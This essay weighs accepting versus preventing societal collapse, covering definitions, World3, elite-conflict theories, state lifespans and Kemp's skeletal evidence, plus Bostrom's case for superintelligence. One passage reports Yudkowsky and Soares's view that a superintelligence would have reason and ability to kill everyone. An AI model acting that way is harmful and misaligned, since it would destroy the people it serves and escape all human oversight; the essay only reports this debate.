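# Whether to Accept or Prevent Societal Collapse, and the Risks of Relying on AI to Prevent It

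## What the question is and what its terms mean

Societal collapse is a lasting, hard-to-reverse loss of a society's capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people. Archaeologists and historians have studied it mainly in ancient states, such as the Western Roman Empire and the Classic Maya cities. Other writers think it could happen to the industrial world. Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) lists the causes his contemporaries feared: nuclear war, resource depletion, economic decline, ecological crises and political disintegration. Many people would now add climate change and artificial intelligence.

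People who take the prospect of collapse seriously disagree about what to do. Some would accept it, which means letting social and ecological problems run their course and adapting to whatever follows, but not trying to bring a collapse about. Others would prevent collapse by ordinary means: emission cuts, arms control, disease surveillance, food reserves, better institutions, and software built for particular tasks. A third option is to build powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at or above the level of human experts, and rely on it for the problems that politics and science have failed to solve.

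Two of these three options do not involve superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field). Without it, a society could give up on preventing collapse or work hard to prevent it, and the odds may be very different in each case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, groups these two options together when he describes a choice between "different risky trajectories". Humanity either forgoes superintelligence and goes on living with disease, ageing and a risk of catastrophe that he expects to grow as other technologies appear, or builds it and takes on the dangers of AI itself. He is right that neither path is safe.

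Evidence that a collapse would be terrible is a reason not to accept it, but not a reason to prefer AI to ordinary prevention. Similarly, evidence that AI is dangerous does not justify accepting collapse as long as ordinary prevention remains possible. A person can also favour one option now and another later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the firmest opponents of superintelligence, propose a ban with no time limit, but Bostrom reads them as wanting it built eventually, after a very long delay.

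### Two meanings of collapse

Tainter treats collapse as a political process. A society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". By "established" he means that the society had been at that level, or developing toward it, for more than one or two generations, so he excludes the Carolingian Empire, which he considers a failed attempt at empire-building. By "rapid" he means within a few decades at most; he counts a slower loss as weakness and decline. The signs of collapse include less social stratification, specialised work, central control, trade and monumental building, and a smaller territory under one government.

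Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, test definitions of this sort against the end of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century. Imperial governments lost control of vast territories within a few decades, the hierarchy of coloniser over colonised flattened, and single political units broke into many. These changes include several of Tainter's signs of collapse, yet most people would celebrate the result. The loss of hierarchy therefore cannot in itself be what makes collapse bad.

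A defender of Tainter could reply that decolonisation was not a collapse even by his definition, since the former imperial powers and many of the new states had ministries, courts, armies and specialised economies. That may well be right, but a second case is harder to answer because it comes from Tainter's own work. In the seventh century the Byzantine Empire sharply cut the size of its government and fell back on an economy of self-sufficient manors, and Tainter credits this simplification with rejuvenating the empire. Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change*, point out that his definition seems to class the same episode as a collapse. Tainter could answer that Byzantium never dropped a full level of complexity. Steel and colleagues reply that if a society can save itself by becoming simpler, loss of complexity is still a poor definition of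 its failure. Tainter also treats inequality and the variety of social roles as the two dimensions of complexity, so a society that merely became more equal would become less complex.

These objections don't affect Tainter's explanation of why states fall apart. He wrote as an archaeologist, and archaeologists can find abandoned palaces more easily than evidence that a society lost its capacity to feed people. He also believed that the two losses go together, because when the overarching structure fails, he wrote, people can no longer rely on defence, internal order, public works or deliveries of food. But that is an empirical claim that historians can check case by case, and a definition of collapse that assumed it would settle the question in advance.

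Steel and his co-authors start instead from a house that has fallen down. It no longer gives shelter, the damage runs through the whole building, and only reconstruction would put it right. By analogy, a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of the majority of its population, at a minimum water, food and security, in a way that is pervasive and difficult to reverse. Several things follow from the wording:

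- A three-day power cut after a storm is not a collapse, because it is soon over.
- The test is capacity, not conduct. A government that deliberately starves part of its population commits a crime, but its society may still have the means to feed everyone.
- The fall of a government is not enough. Local authorities, firms, charities and trade networks may between them keep people supplied after a state has failed.
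- The size of the existing population matters. If farms that fed a million people can now feed only a hundred thousand, the food system has collapsed, even if it could serve the smaller number indefinitely.

The last point matters for hopes of a simpler life after industrial society, because such a life could be sustainable but impossible for nearly everyone to adopt. Steel, Belotti and colleagues remark that hunting, gathering and burning organic material might sustain several thousand people but not the roughly 8 billion now alive.

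The two definitions also differ on speed. Tainter allows a few decades, whereas Steel and his co-authors accept that a collapse may take a century or more. The same event can also count as a collapse under one definition but not the other. Steel, Phillips and colleagues (2024) argue in *A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse* that an empire that breaks up into working independent states has lost complexity but has not suffered societal collapse. If independence led to a long war that cut most people off from food and safety, the breakup could count as societal collapse under their definition.

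Scholars agree that the classic Maya's class of divine kings declined sharply, but they disagree about whether Maya society collapsed with it. The capacity definition makes this a question of fact, because the answer depends on why the population of the cities fell. Deaths from hunger, disease and war would point to collapse, while migration in search of better opportunities would point to adaptation. Whether society in Tuvalu, a Pacific island state that may lose its territory to the sea, will collapse likewise depends on what happens to its people. It would have collapsed if they became stateless refugees without shelter or medical care. It need not collapse, even if the islands are lost, if other countries admit them and continue to recognise their government.

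The capacity definition has its own drawbacks. A society in which 40% of people had lost secure access to food would not yet count as collapsed, because the threshold is a majority. The definition also makes harm part of what collapse means, so anyone who uses it and favours acceptance cannot call collapse harmless. They must argue that collapse is unavoidable, that prevention would be worse, or that later benefits justify the suffering. Some of the writers who expect a collapse define it this way, so the disagreement about acceptance is not only about what the word means. Yves Cochet, a French politician associated with the movement known as collapsology, describes collapse as a condition in which most people no longer receive water, food, housing, clothing, energy, transport and security.

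### Collapse, extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the death of every human being, and even a terrible collapse can leave many people alive. If a disaster killed 99.99% of 8 billion people, about 800,000 would survive.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. According to the entry *Existential catastrophe* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a collapse counts as one only if it is global and irreversible. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

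| Event | Societal collapse? | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empire breaks up into working independent states | No | No | No |
| One country loses, for generations, the capacity to feed and protect most of its people | Yes | No | No |
| Industrial society fails worldwide, and later generations rebuild it | Yes | No | No |
| Industrial society fails worldwide, and nobody ever rebuilds it | Yes | No | Yes |
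| A tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow rules the world but keeps everyone fed | No | No | Yes |
| Every human being dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third and fourth rows differ only in whether recovery follows the collapse. Recovery means regaining the capacities needed to sustain a technological civilisation, and people living through the collapse could not know whether it would happen.

People with different values will also disagree about what counts as "potential". Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, which the review *Extinction of the human species* adopts, refers to humanity's potential for "desirable future development". A reader who thinks that small farming communities offer the best human life could see industrial civilisation disappear permanently and deny that any such potential had been lost. Those who accept collapse and those who dread it disagree partly about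 what a good future would contain, and no estimate of probabilities will resolve that part of the disagreement.

### Risks of waiting and risks of acting

Background risk, which other writers call state risk, is danger that accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. The standard example, in the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, is an asteroid. Unless someone deflects it, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029 because there is one more year in which it can happen. If the chance of disaster is *h* every year, the chance of at least one disaster in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*. For example, a hypothetical annual risk of one in a thousand comes to about 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

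Transition risk, or step risk, is the risk of moving from one situation to another. People face it once, and its size generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. The arrival of superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example. Unlike background risk, which always gives people some reason to hurry toward a safer state, transition risk creates no presumption in favor of speed. Delay helps only if people use the time to make the transition safer.

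Bostrom explains the trade-off through a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that gradually rises and accumulates. Bypass surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death but offers the prospect of many healthy years if it succeeds. The patient can also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but that means more days with the disease. Untreated disease stands for background risk, surgery for the transition to superintelligence, and the better surgeon for progress in AI safety. Bostrom offers this comparison to replace Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to pull the trigger is perfectly safe.

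This comparison works as a correction to the roulette image, but it fits the question of collapse less well. The fatal condition in Bostrom's paper is mostly the mortality of individuals, and he cites 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes. Every person now alive will die without some great medical advance, but a society can outlive all its present members. The claim that civilisation also has a fatal condition needs its own evidence. Many heart patients can also take drugs and change their diet, which roughly corresponds to ordinary ways of preventing collapse.

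Another part of the question is who must consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. A patient risks one life, whereas the builders of superintelligence would risk everyone's. Häggström concedes that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a complete prohibition, and asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. His objection does not dispute Bostrom's odds, so someone could accept every figure in Bostrom's paper and still deny that a handful of companies may act on them.

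### Whose interests count

Bostrom restricts his analysis to people alive today. This is a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Suppose a government can either cure a disease among its citizens or raise the birth rate so that more happy people live in the future. On this view, the extra births give the government no reason to forgo the cure, because nobody suffers by never being conceived.

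On an impersonal view, the good lives of people who might never exist also count. If a virus left every living person healthy but sterile, the last generation might live comfortably, but on this view the loss would still be immense because all the generations that could have followed would never exist.

The choice between a person-affecting and an impersonal view affects how bad a collapse looks beside extinction. If one disaster killed 99% of humanity and another killed everybody, the second would be worse on a person-affecting view mainly because it also killed the remaining 80 million people, a small addition to the 7.9 billion dead in both. On the impersonal view, the loss of that last 1% may matter more than all the other deaths, since the survivors could have had descendants for thousands of generations. A person-affecting view also weakens the hope of renewal as a reason to accept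 collapse. People born centuries after a collapse would mostly be different individuals from those who would have lived without it, so on this view their good lives do little to offset the deaths of people living now.

### Who holds which position

Environmentalists who accept collapse, such as the British academic Jem Bendell and the French collapsologists, regard it as likely or unavoidable and want people to prepare for life during and after it. Historians and archaeologists of collapse, such as Tainter, mostly ask why complex societies collapsed, though some also draw lessons for the present. Longtermists, such as Ord, give great moral weight to future generations and fear extinction and unrecoverable collapse most. Bostrom's earlier work helped found this school. AI optimists expect powerful AI to solve problems that no one has yet solved. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,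 wrote in 2024 of compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. Opponents of superintelligence, among whom Yudkowsky and Soares are some of the most extreme, want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They think a superintelligence would have both a reason and the ability to kill everyone. Steven Adler stresses in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this prediction is not about today's AI systems.

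## How a modern society could collapse, and whether that is inevitable

People who accept collapse often do so because they believe that nobody can stop it. To support that belief, they have to do more than list dangers. They have to show what builds up inside a society, what event turns the build-up into failure, and why people could not step in beforehand. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023), a review of collapse theories, observes that Rome had survived earlier barbarian attacks and Minoan Crete had survived earlier earthquakes. An explanation that names only the final shock leaves out why the society could no longer withstand it.

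Four proposed explanations address that gap: the burden of complexity, the depletion of resources, the behaviour of elites, and the spread of failures through networks. A real collapse could involve all four.

### Diminishing returns on complexity

In Tainter's explanation, societies become more complex as they solve problems. A kingdom that suffers raids recruits an army. It then needs tax collectors to pay the soldiers, clerks to check the tax collectors, and roads to move everyone. All of this costs money every year, even when there are no raids. People also tend to use the cheapest solutions first, so later ones bring less benefit for the same expense.

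Roman traces the idea to the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that farmers can get more food from a field by irrigating and fertilising it, but they get less food for each hour of work. Tainter extended this to problem-solving in general. In one of his examples, the United States produced as many patent applications in 1958 as in 1946, but needed twice as many scientists and engineers and three times the investment. In another, Rome's early conquests were so profitable that its citizens stopped paying taxes, but later wars cost more than they brought in, and emperors debased the currency to cover the difference.

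An invented example shows how this could make a society fragile. Suppose *C* units of complexity use *C* units of resources and yield a benefit of 10√*C*, so the net benefit is 10√*C* − *C*. The net benefit stops rising at *C* = 25, where one more unit of complexity yields one more unit of benefit (5/√*C* = 1). The last column shows what remains in a year when a war or a bad harvest takes 10 units from the society.

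| Complexity and its cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Net benefit after a shock of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| 49 | 70 | 21 | 11 |
| 81 | 90 | 9 | −1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | −10 |

At a complexity level of 81, the society is larger and more elaborate than it was at 25, but it cannot absorb a shock that it would easily have survived then. At 100, its people would be no worse off without the complexity.

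Nothing in the formula makes a society go past 25, and a society at 81 could gain 16 units by cutting back. Tainter's argument therefore needs a further claim, that complexity is much easier to add than to remove. Roman gives a version of this claim, arguing that governments seldom reform old structures radically and instead enlarge them or add new ones beside them. Officials also have an interest in keeping their posts, and a state can't safely disband its army while its enemies keep theirs. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't always stop a state from cutting back. The Byzantine state did so and survived.

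For the same reason, Tainter overstates his case when he writes that collapse becomes "a mathematical likelihood" once marginal returns decline (quoted in *Fragile, impermanent things*, a profile of him). In the example, marginal returns decline from the first unit, yet the society gains from every unit up to 25.

Tainter thinks a society can escape by finding more energy. In *Sustainability of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1995) names two remedies: knowledge of where a society stands in the process, and more energy for solving problems. If a new fuel raised the benefit in the example from 10√*C* to 12√*C*, the best level of complexity would rise from 25 to 36, and the net benefit would not reach zero until 144. Industrial societies have had such energy subsidies for two centuries. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, Tainter (1996) argues that the subsidy has to keep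 growing because solving problems takes more and more resources.

The modern evidence for falling returns is fairly strong. Roman cites drug research, where the number of discoveries per dollar fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. However, a society can live with falling returns for a long time if it has more money and more researchers each decade. Nobody has a unit for measuring a whole society's complexity, so nobody can find the point at which its burdens outweigh its benefits. The cause of a decline is also hard to identify. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2019) presents a simple model of an economy that depends on a non-renewable resource, and the model produces a curve much like Tainter's. A historian who finds such a curve therefore can't conclude that complexity caused the decline, because depletion might have.

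### Resource overshoot

Depletion is central to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists and economists. The researchers built a computer model, World3, which simulates the world from 1900 to 2100. Its main quantities are stocks, meaning amounts that rise or fall over time: people, industrial capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution.

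Two feedbacks drive growth. More people have more children, who become parents themselves 15 to 30 years later, and more factories produce more goods with which to build factories. Growth uses up resources and releases pollution, and the best-known run of the model ends in the following way:

1. Industry depletes the resources it depends on, and its output begins to fall.
2. Agriculture receives less investment, so food production falls too.
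3. Death rates rise and the population shrinks.

Delays make it worse. In the World3 model, the default delay between the release of persistent pollution and its harm is 20 years. If emissions grow by 2% a year, they will be 49% higher by the time today's emissions do their harm. A society that waits for the damage before it acts will already have passed the safe level, which is called overshoot.

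If use of a resource keeps growing, doubling the reserves less than doubles how long they last. A mineral deposit that would last 50 years with use growing at 3% a year would last only about 69 years if it were twice as large. When the MIT team doubled the initial resources in World3 and added recycling, the simulation still ended in collapse, this time from pollution. Widespread use of better technology postponed the decline until near the end of the century. Only a scenario in which people deliberately stabilised population, production and resource use avoided overshoot.

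Economists objected that the model left out much of how people respond to scarcity. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so miners look for more and manufacturers switch to other materials. This is a serious objection to a model with fixed relationships, but it applies less to pollution, which usually has no price unless a government sets one.

Later researchers compared the model with what happened. Graham Turner found in 2008 and again in 2012 that the data best fitted the original standard run, which ends in collapse through depletion. But when Herrington (2021) compared four scenarios in *Update to limits to growth*, the data most closely fitted those with doubled resources and with broad use of technology. Both indicated that growth would stop within about a decade, but only the doubled-resources scenario showed a collapse pattern. The stabilised world scenario fitted worst.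 Herrington adds that the differences between the scenarios were rarely big and sometimes insignificant, so her ranking is weak evidence about which future is coming.

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues changed the model's settings to fit the last 50 years better. They selected 35 settings, varied them one at a time, kept whatever reduced the total error, and repeated this. The error fell by 18% compared with the standard run. The new version again collapsed through resource depletion, with the decline starting between 2024 and 2030, but pollution peaked about 50 years later.

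That window has already opened, but there are several reasons not to treat it as a forecast. With the new settings, the model fits the data better overall but fits food and human welfare worse. Some of the settings are also odd. The average life of industrial capital rose from 2 years to about 15, and the labour-force participation fraction came out at 1.02, which would mean more workers than people available to work. The settings seem partly to compensate for faults elsewhere in the model. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak. They had to use carbon dioxide concentration to represent all pollution and fossil fuel consumption to represent all resources, and pollution and resources are the two sectors that determine which kind of collapse the model produces.

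A more basic problem is that nearly all the data come from a period of growth. A population that will level off and one that will crash can follow almost the same curve on the way up. Nebel and colleagues say the relationships in World3 hold only during growth, because people would rearrange their economies during a collapse. So the comparisons support the claim that the world has grown roughly as it does in the model, but they provide little evidence about whether it will collapse the same way.

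### Inequality and rival elites

World3 has no governments or social classes, so it can't represent a society that has enough food and still breaks down. Peter Turchin's structural-demographic theory is about such breakdowns. Its actors are the general population, the elites and the state. Turchin and others have used it mainly to explain rebellions and revolutions.

The process begins when workers become plentiful and wages stagnate. Employers and landowners gain, and more families have the money and education to seek high positions, but the number of positions grows more slowly. If a country has 100 top posts and 120 people who expect one, 20 are disappointed. If the number of candidates doubles to 240 while the posts stay at 100, 140 are disappointed, seven times as many. Some of them will look for support among the badly paid, while a state short of revenue finds it harder to pay its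 soldiers or buy off its opponents. A lost war, a bankruptcy or a disputed succession can then start a civil conflict that a more united society would have avoided. Higher wages, taxes on the rich and fewer aspiring rulers would all relieve the pressure, but the people who must agree to these reforms are often those who would lose by them.

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, puts domination at the centre. In the interview *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, he uses the name "Goliaths" for kingdoms and empires in which the state dominates citizens and the rich dominate the poor. *The people's history of collapse*, a review of his book *Goliath's Curse*, agrees with him that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them more resilient. One plausible reason is that people who get little from a state have little reason to defend it, and rulers who hear no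 complaints learn of problems late. (Kemp also thinks that many people were better off once such states had gone.)

Some statistical evidence supports the part about participation. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) reports simulations in which full democracies lasted about three times as long as autocracies. The share of simulated regimes still surviving fell below 1% after 287 years for autocracies and 1,450 years for democracies. The figure for democracies is an extrapolation, since no democracy has existed that long. A regime can also end without its society collapsing.

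Roman objects more generally that inequality and quarrels among elites exist in nearly every complex society at nearly every time, so they can't by themselves explain why a society failed when it did. This is a good objection to older theories that blamed a loss of civic virtue. Turchin can answer it better, because wages, state debts and the number of candidates for office all change over time, and historians can sometimes measure them.

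If strains of this kind accumulate, older states should be more likely to fail than young ones. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) tested this with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to measure how the risk of death changes with age. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the study used two databases, one with 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and another with 291 political units. In both, the risk that a state would end rose steeply during roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off.

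The result fits Tainter's theory as well as Turchin's and Kemp's. Scheffer and colleagues list growing inequality, extractive institutions, environmental damage and rising complexity as possible causes, but their data on lifespans do not distinguish between them. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, also explains that the recorded "end" of a state may be a full collapse of its institutions, a change of political form such as Rome's from republic to empire, or merely a coup that put a new dynasty on the throne. He hopes to separate these in later versions. Until someone does, the study is evidence about how long governments last, and only indirect evidence about societal collapse.

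### Failures that spread

Modern societies also depend on networks that no ancient state had. To get food from distant farms, a city relies on fuel depots, refrigerated warehouses, card payments and mobile phones, nearly all of which need electricity. Companies add to the risk of failure when they save money by holding smaller stocks, using fewer suppliers and running equipment close to its limit.

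Five power lines that can each carry 100 units illustrate what happens next. If each normally carries 70 and one fails, the other four carry 87.5 each, which is safe. If each normally carries 85 and one fails, the other four must carry about 106 each, which is over their limit. Another line fails, the remaining three must carry about 142 each, and soon they fail too. A modest increase in normal use has turned a local fault into a total blackout. The blackout can then stop water pumps, petrol stations and phone masts, including those that the repair crews need.

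Links between places also protect them. If two regions each have a one in ten chance of a failed harvest, and the failures are independent, both will fail in only one year in a hundred. In the other bad years, the region with a good harvest can feed the other. Trade offers this protection as long as harvests don't fail everywhere at once and governments allow exports. A drought across several exporting countries, followed by export bans, would remove the protection when importers needed it most. Kemp and his co-authors, in an article that Resilience quotes, point to the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and Covid-19 as examples of connections making a shock larger. Both did enormous damage, but most of the world kept the capacity to feed and protect its people, so they are also evidence that governments and firms can contain a spreading failure.

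Climate change could strain many of these networks together. Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, distinguish three ways in which it might lead to collapse:

- Heat, drought, floods and rising seas could directly destroy the farming and water supplies on which people depend.
- Food shortages could lead to political conflict, export bans or war, and these would both spread the harm and weaken efforts to adapt.
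- A society that climate change has already weakened could fall to something else, such as a pandemic.

They describe collapse as a sequence that might begin in a few vulnerable places. They suggest the Syrian civil war as an example, in which drought combined with existing political conflict and bad government. Collapse might then spread until only some large cities and national governments remained, all short of food and water. In the worst case, those would fail too, and people would abandon practically every large city on Earth. The whole process could take a century or more.

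Steel and colleagues stress that these scenarios are not predictions, and they call any account of how a collapse could become global "somewhat speculative", because historians have studied only local ones. Their paper calls for research because climate scientists had said very little about collapse and had left the subject mostly to journalists, philosophers and novelists. Steel and colleagues want researchers to study successful adaptation as well as failure. Several cities that sank relative to the sea, for instance, built large defences and extended their coastlines instead of emptying. Other networks can be protected too. Engineers can add spare capacity and switches that isolate a fault, and governments can keep food reserves, but these measures cost money in ordinary years, so there are usually too few of them.

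### Do states age as organisms do?

States do not age quite as people do, which weakens the strongest-sounding argument for inevitability, that societies are mortal in the way people are. A person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, as Washington State University explains in its account of *The vulnerability of aging states*, so hardly anyone lives much past 100. The study found that the risk for states also rises with age at first, but then levels off. After that, a state that has lasted 400 years is no closer to its end than one that has lasted 200. This pattern sets no maximum age, and some states in the study persisted for millennia.

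Even the early rise in risk may not be real. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 empires, which Kemp describes, found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The larger databases could show a rise only because they contain too few short-lived states, as *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand, 2024) explains. A state that lasted ten years may have left no ruins or inscriptions, or historians may have classed it as a revolt. Leaving out such states would make young states look safer than they were.

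Wand expresses this with two formulas. If the risk of ending never changes, the number of states that last *t* years is proportional to exp(−*at*). If the chance that a state enters the records rises with its lifespan as 1 − exp(−*bt*), the recorded lifespans follow the product of the two formulas. For example, if *a* and *b* are both 1/200, a state that lasted 10 years has a 5% chance of appearing in the records, and one that lasted 400 years has an 86% chance. The most common recorded lifespan is then about 139 years, even though the yearly risk was the same at every age.

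When Wand fitted this model to the 324 states, it did almost exactly as well as the model in which risk rises, and slightly worse on the second database. He does not claim to have refuted Scheffer and colleagues, who had acknowledged gaps in their records. But his result means that the ageing of states is a reasonable hypothesis that has not yet been established.

States also differ in kind from organisms, because a state can replace its constitution, army, tax system and ruling class over time, while a person can't replace their heart, lungs and brain in turn and live another thousand years. Scheffer told the University of Exeter that some past societies survived crises by reinventing themselves, but he also warned that modern societies are not "immune" to the mechanisms that destabilised earlier ones. Both can be true, in which case collapse is a danger that people may be able to manage.

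### From past frequency to future probability

Another argument for inevitability, that every civilisation so far has fallen, is weaker than it sounds. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) reports that Scheffer and colleagues left out states from after 1800, partly because those states still exist. A sample of states that have ended can show how long they lasted, but not that all states must end. Their other reason was that modern states work in fundamentally different ways, so the result may not apply to them.

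Suppose someone applies it anyway. An average life of 200 years with a constant risk means a 0.5% chance of ending each year, or 39% over a century. If only one in ten of those endings was a collapse in which most people lost food and security, the chance per century falls to about 5%. Nobody knows whether one in ten is right. Both figures also apply to a single state, while the fear today is that many states will fail together. Premodern history has no worldwide industrial collapse from which to calculate a frequency.

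If the background risk of collapse never falls, collapse becomes almost certain eventually, but people may be able to reduce the risk. If the chance of collapse is 10% this century and people halve it in each century after that, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the chance that collapse never happens, even over unlimited time, is about 81%. Whether collapse is inevitable therefore depends on whether people can keep reducing the risk, not on how much time lies ahead. Someone who thinks it is inevitable has to show that they can't. Tainter offers the best argument for this. He thinks each reduction will take more resources than the last, but he also allows that new energy could supply them.

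Estimates that ignore causes are too vague to help. The physicist J. Richard Gott reasoned that if we observe something at a random moment of its existence, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls within the middle 95% of its lifespan. Its remaining life should then be between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. For the human species, Roman reports, this gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. For an industrial society about 250 years old, it gives between 6 and nearly 10,000 more years. The method also assumes that the present moment is nothing special, which is hard to believe when population and technology have changed so fast.

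This leaves judgements about particular dangers, such as the probabilities in Ord's *The Precipice*, but those concern existential catastrophe, not collapse. Steel and colleagues give no probability for the climate scenarios and argue only that there is no solid basis for dismissing the severe ones. Cheap renewable energy and national pledges may keep warming well below the worst levels, but governments may break their pledges, and coal use reached a record in 2021. A figure for the chance of societal collapse this century would have to combine guesses about emissions, wars, harvests and the competence of future governments, several of which depend on what people decide to do.

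## Who gained and who lost in past collapses, and why a modern one would differ

Collapse would be easier to accept if it usually left ordinary people better off. Luke Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that it often did, and that most people believe otherwise because the rich and powerful wrote the records. After Egypt's Old Kingdom fell, around 2181 BC, a provincial governor named Ankhtifi boasted in his tomb that he had governed while all Upper Egypt starved and people ate their own children. Kemp writes in *The rewards of ruin* that there are signs of drought and fighting from that time, but none of mass death or cannibalism. Ordinary people's graves became more common and richer. Ankhtifi also had a motive to exaggerate, since a worse famine made him look like a better governor.

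By collapse, Kemp mainly means the sudden loss of hierarchical government, dense urban populations and large amounts of energy (The Tyee, 2025). Kemp says the average person might not have noticed the fall of the Akkadian Empire or the Third Dynasty of Ur. Cases like these show that people can do well without an empire, but they aren't evidence that people can do well when their society can no longer feed and protect them.

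### The evidence for gains

Kemp draws on 324 case studies, from Bronze Age empires to Somalia, according to The Irish Times review of *Goliath's Curse*. But his index of states records how long they lasted, and the evidence about their subjects' welfare comes from far fewer places. A review in Peace Magazine (2026) reports that he accepts that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record.

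Kemp's main evidence for welfare is height. Children who are often hungry or ill grow less, so the length of adults' bones roughly indicates how well fed and healthy they were as children. In Mycenaean Greece, kings were about 172.5 cm tall on average and peasants about 166.1 cm. After the palace states of the Late Bronze Age fell, men's heights began to rise across the eastern Mediterranean, and women's heights, already rising slowly, rose faster. Kemp finds a similar pattern in Rome. Heights in Italy had been rising before the empire and rose more slowly under it. After it fell, skeletons across continental Europe became taller, with fewer bone lesions and less tooth decay.

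Kemp suggests several reasons why people might have gained:

- Farmers kept the grain that tax collectors used to take, and they could raise animals instead of growing crops to pay the tax.
- People who left crowded cities caught fewer infectious diseases.
- If many people died or moved away, the remaining workers could demand higher wages, as they did after the Black Death.
- Collapse reduced inequality. A review of 28 premodern states found that their inequality of wealth was, on average, more than three-quarters of the theoretical maximum, at which one person owns everything beyond bare subsistence.

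He also thinks that collapse let people escape war and slavery. Rome was at war in more than 90% of the years between 410 and 101 BC, and captives were routinely sold. But this is weak evidence, because that period ended nearly six centuries before the western empire did. The kingdoms that replaced the empire also kept slaves and fought each other, so some people who escaped one master ended up serving another.

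The evidence on violence is mixed too. One assessment of 3,539 skeletons from the Near East found two main waves of injuries, one when the first states formed and another during the transition from the Late Bronze Age to the Iron Age. Kemp attributes the second wave to armed men trying to build new states. Even if this explains the motive, people still suffered these skull fractures during a collapse.

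Somalia is his modern example. In Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile in the magazine Noema, Kemp says that in the decade after the Barre regime fell in 1991, maternal mortality dropped by 30%, mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by 20%. Kemp says elsewhere that Somalia improved much more than its stable neighbours, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to better medicine or foreign aid across the region. However, figures from the end of the decade leave out the many Somalis whom fighting and famine had killed near its start. Somalia could also trade with a world that had not collapsed and receive help from it.

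Kemp acknowledges in *Goliath's Curse* that not everyone gained from collapse. He makes a large exception for regions that had belonged to the Roman Empire for centuries. Their people had come to depend on specialised production and long-distance trade, and many were much worse off when the trade ended. This makes Rome, the most famous collapse, a difficult case for his argument.

### Roman bones

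*Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019), the largest study of the subject, uses more than 35,000 bone measurements from over 10,000 adults who were born between 500 BC and AD 750 and buried within the empire's borders at their greatest extent. It combines the lengths of four arm and leg bones into a single score for each 50-year period. The score fell during the last two centuries BC, reached its lowest point between AD 50 and 100, recovered slowly from the second century, and rose much faster from the fifth.

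This supports Kemp's claim that people grew taller after Rome fell. But the recovery began about three centuries before the western empire ended, so the fall cannot have started it. The pattern appears in nearly every region except the East, where there are few skeletons. In Britain the score rose most between AD 350 and 550, and some of that rise may have come from taller people arriving from the continent.

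The study does not give heights in centimetres, for good reason. *The relation between stature and long bone length in the Roman Empire* (Klein Goldewijk and Jacobs, 2013) found that the usual formulas for converting bone lengths into heights assume body proportions that Romans did not have. This is a reason for caution about Kemp's most striking figure, that Roman citizens were 8 cm shorter than they would have been if earlier growth had continued. That figure is also a comparison with a projected trend. If heights had been rising by 1 cm a century and then stayed level for eight centuries, the shortfall would be 8 cm even though nobody had become shorter.

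The bones are hard to interpret because other measures of living standards moved the opposite way. In Roman Egypt, family incomes rose from about twice subsistence at the start of the first century to about four times subsistence just before a plague struck in 165. The prices and wages in an imperial edict of 301 imply incomes barely above subsistence. People under the empire also ate more meat and a wider range of fruit and vegetables than people before or after.

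Jongman and colleagues think disease is the most plausible explanation. Rome had about a million inhabitants, many Roman houses had a toilet in the kitchen, and the roads and ships that carried food also carried infections. A child could therefore eat better than their great-grandparents and still grow less. If this is right, it supports Kemp's point about leaving crowded cities but not his point about keeping more grain, because diets got worse as bones got longer.

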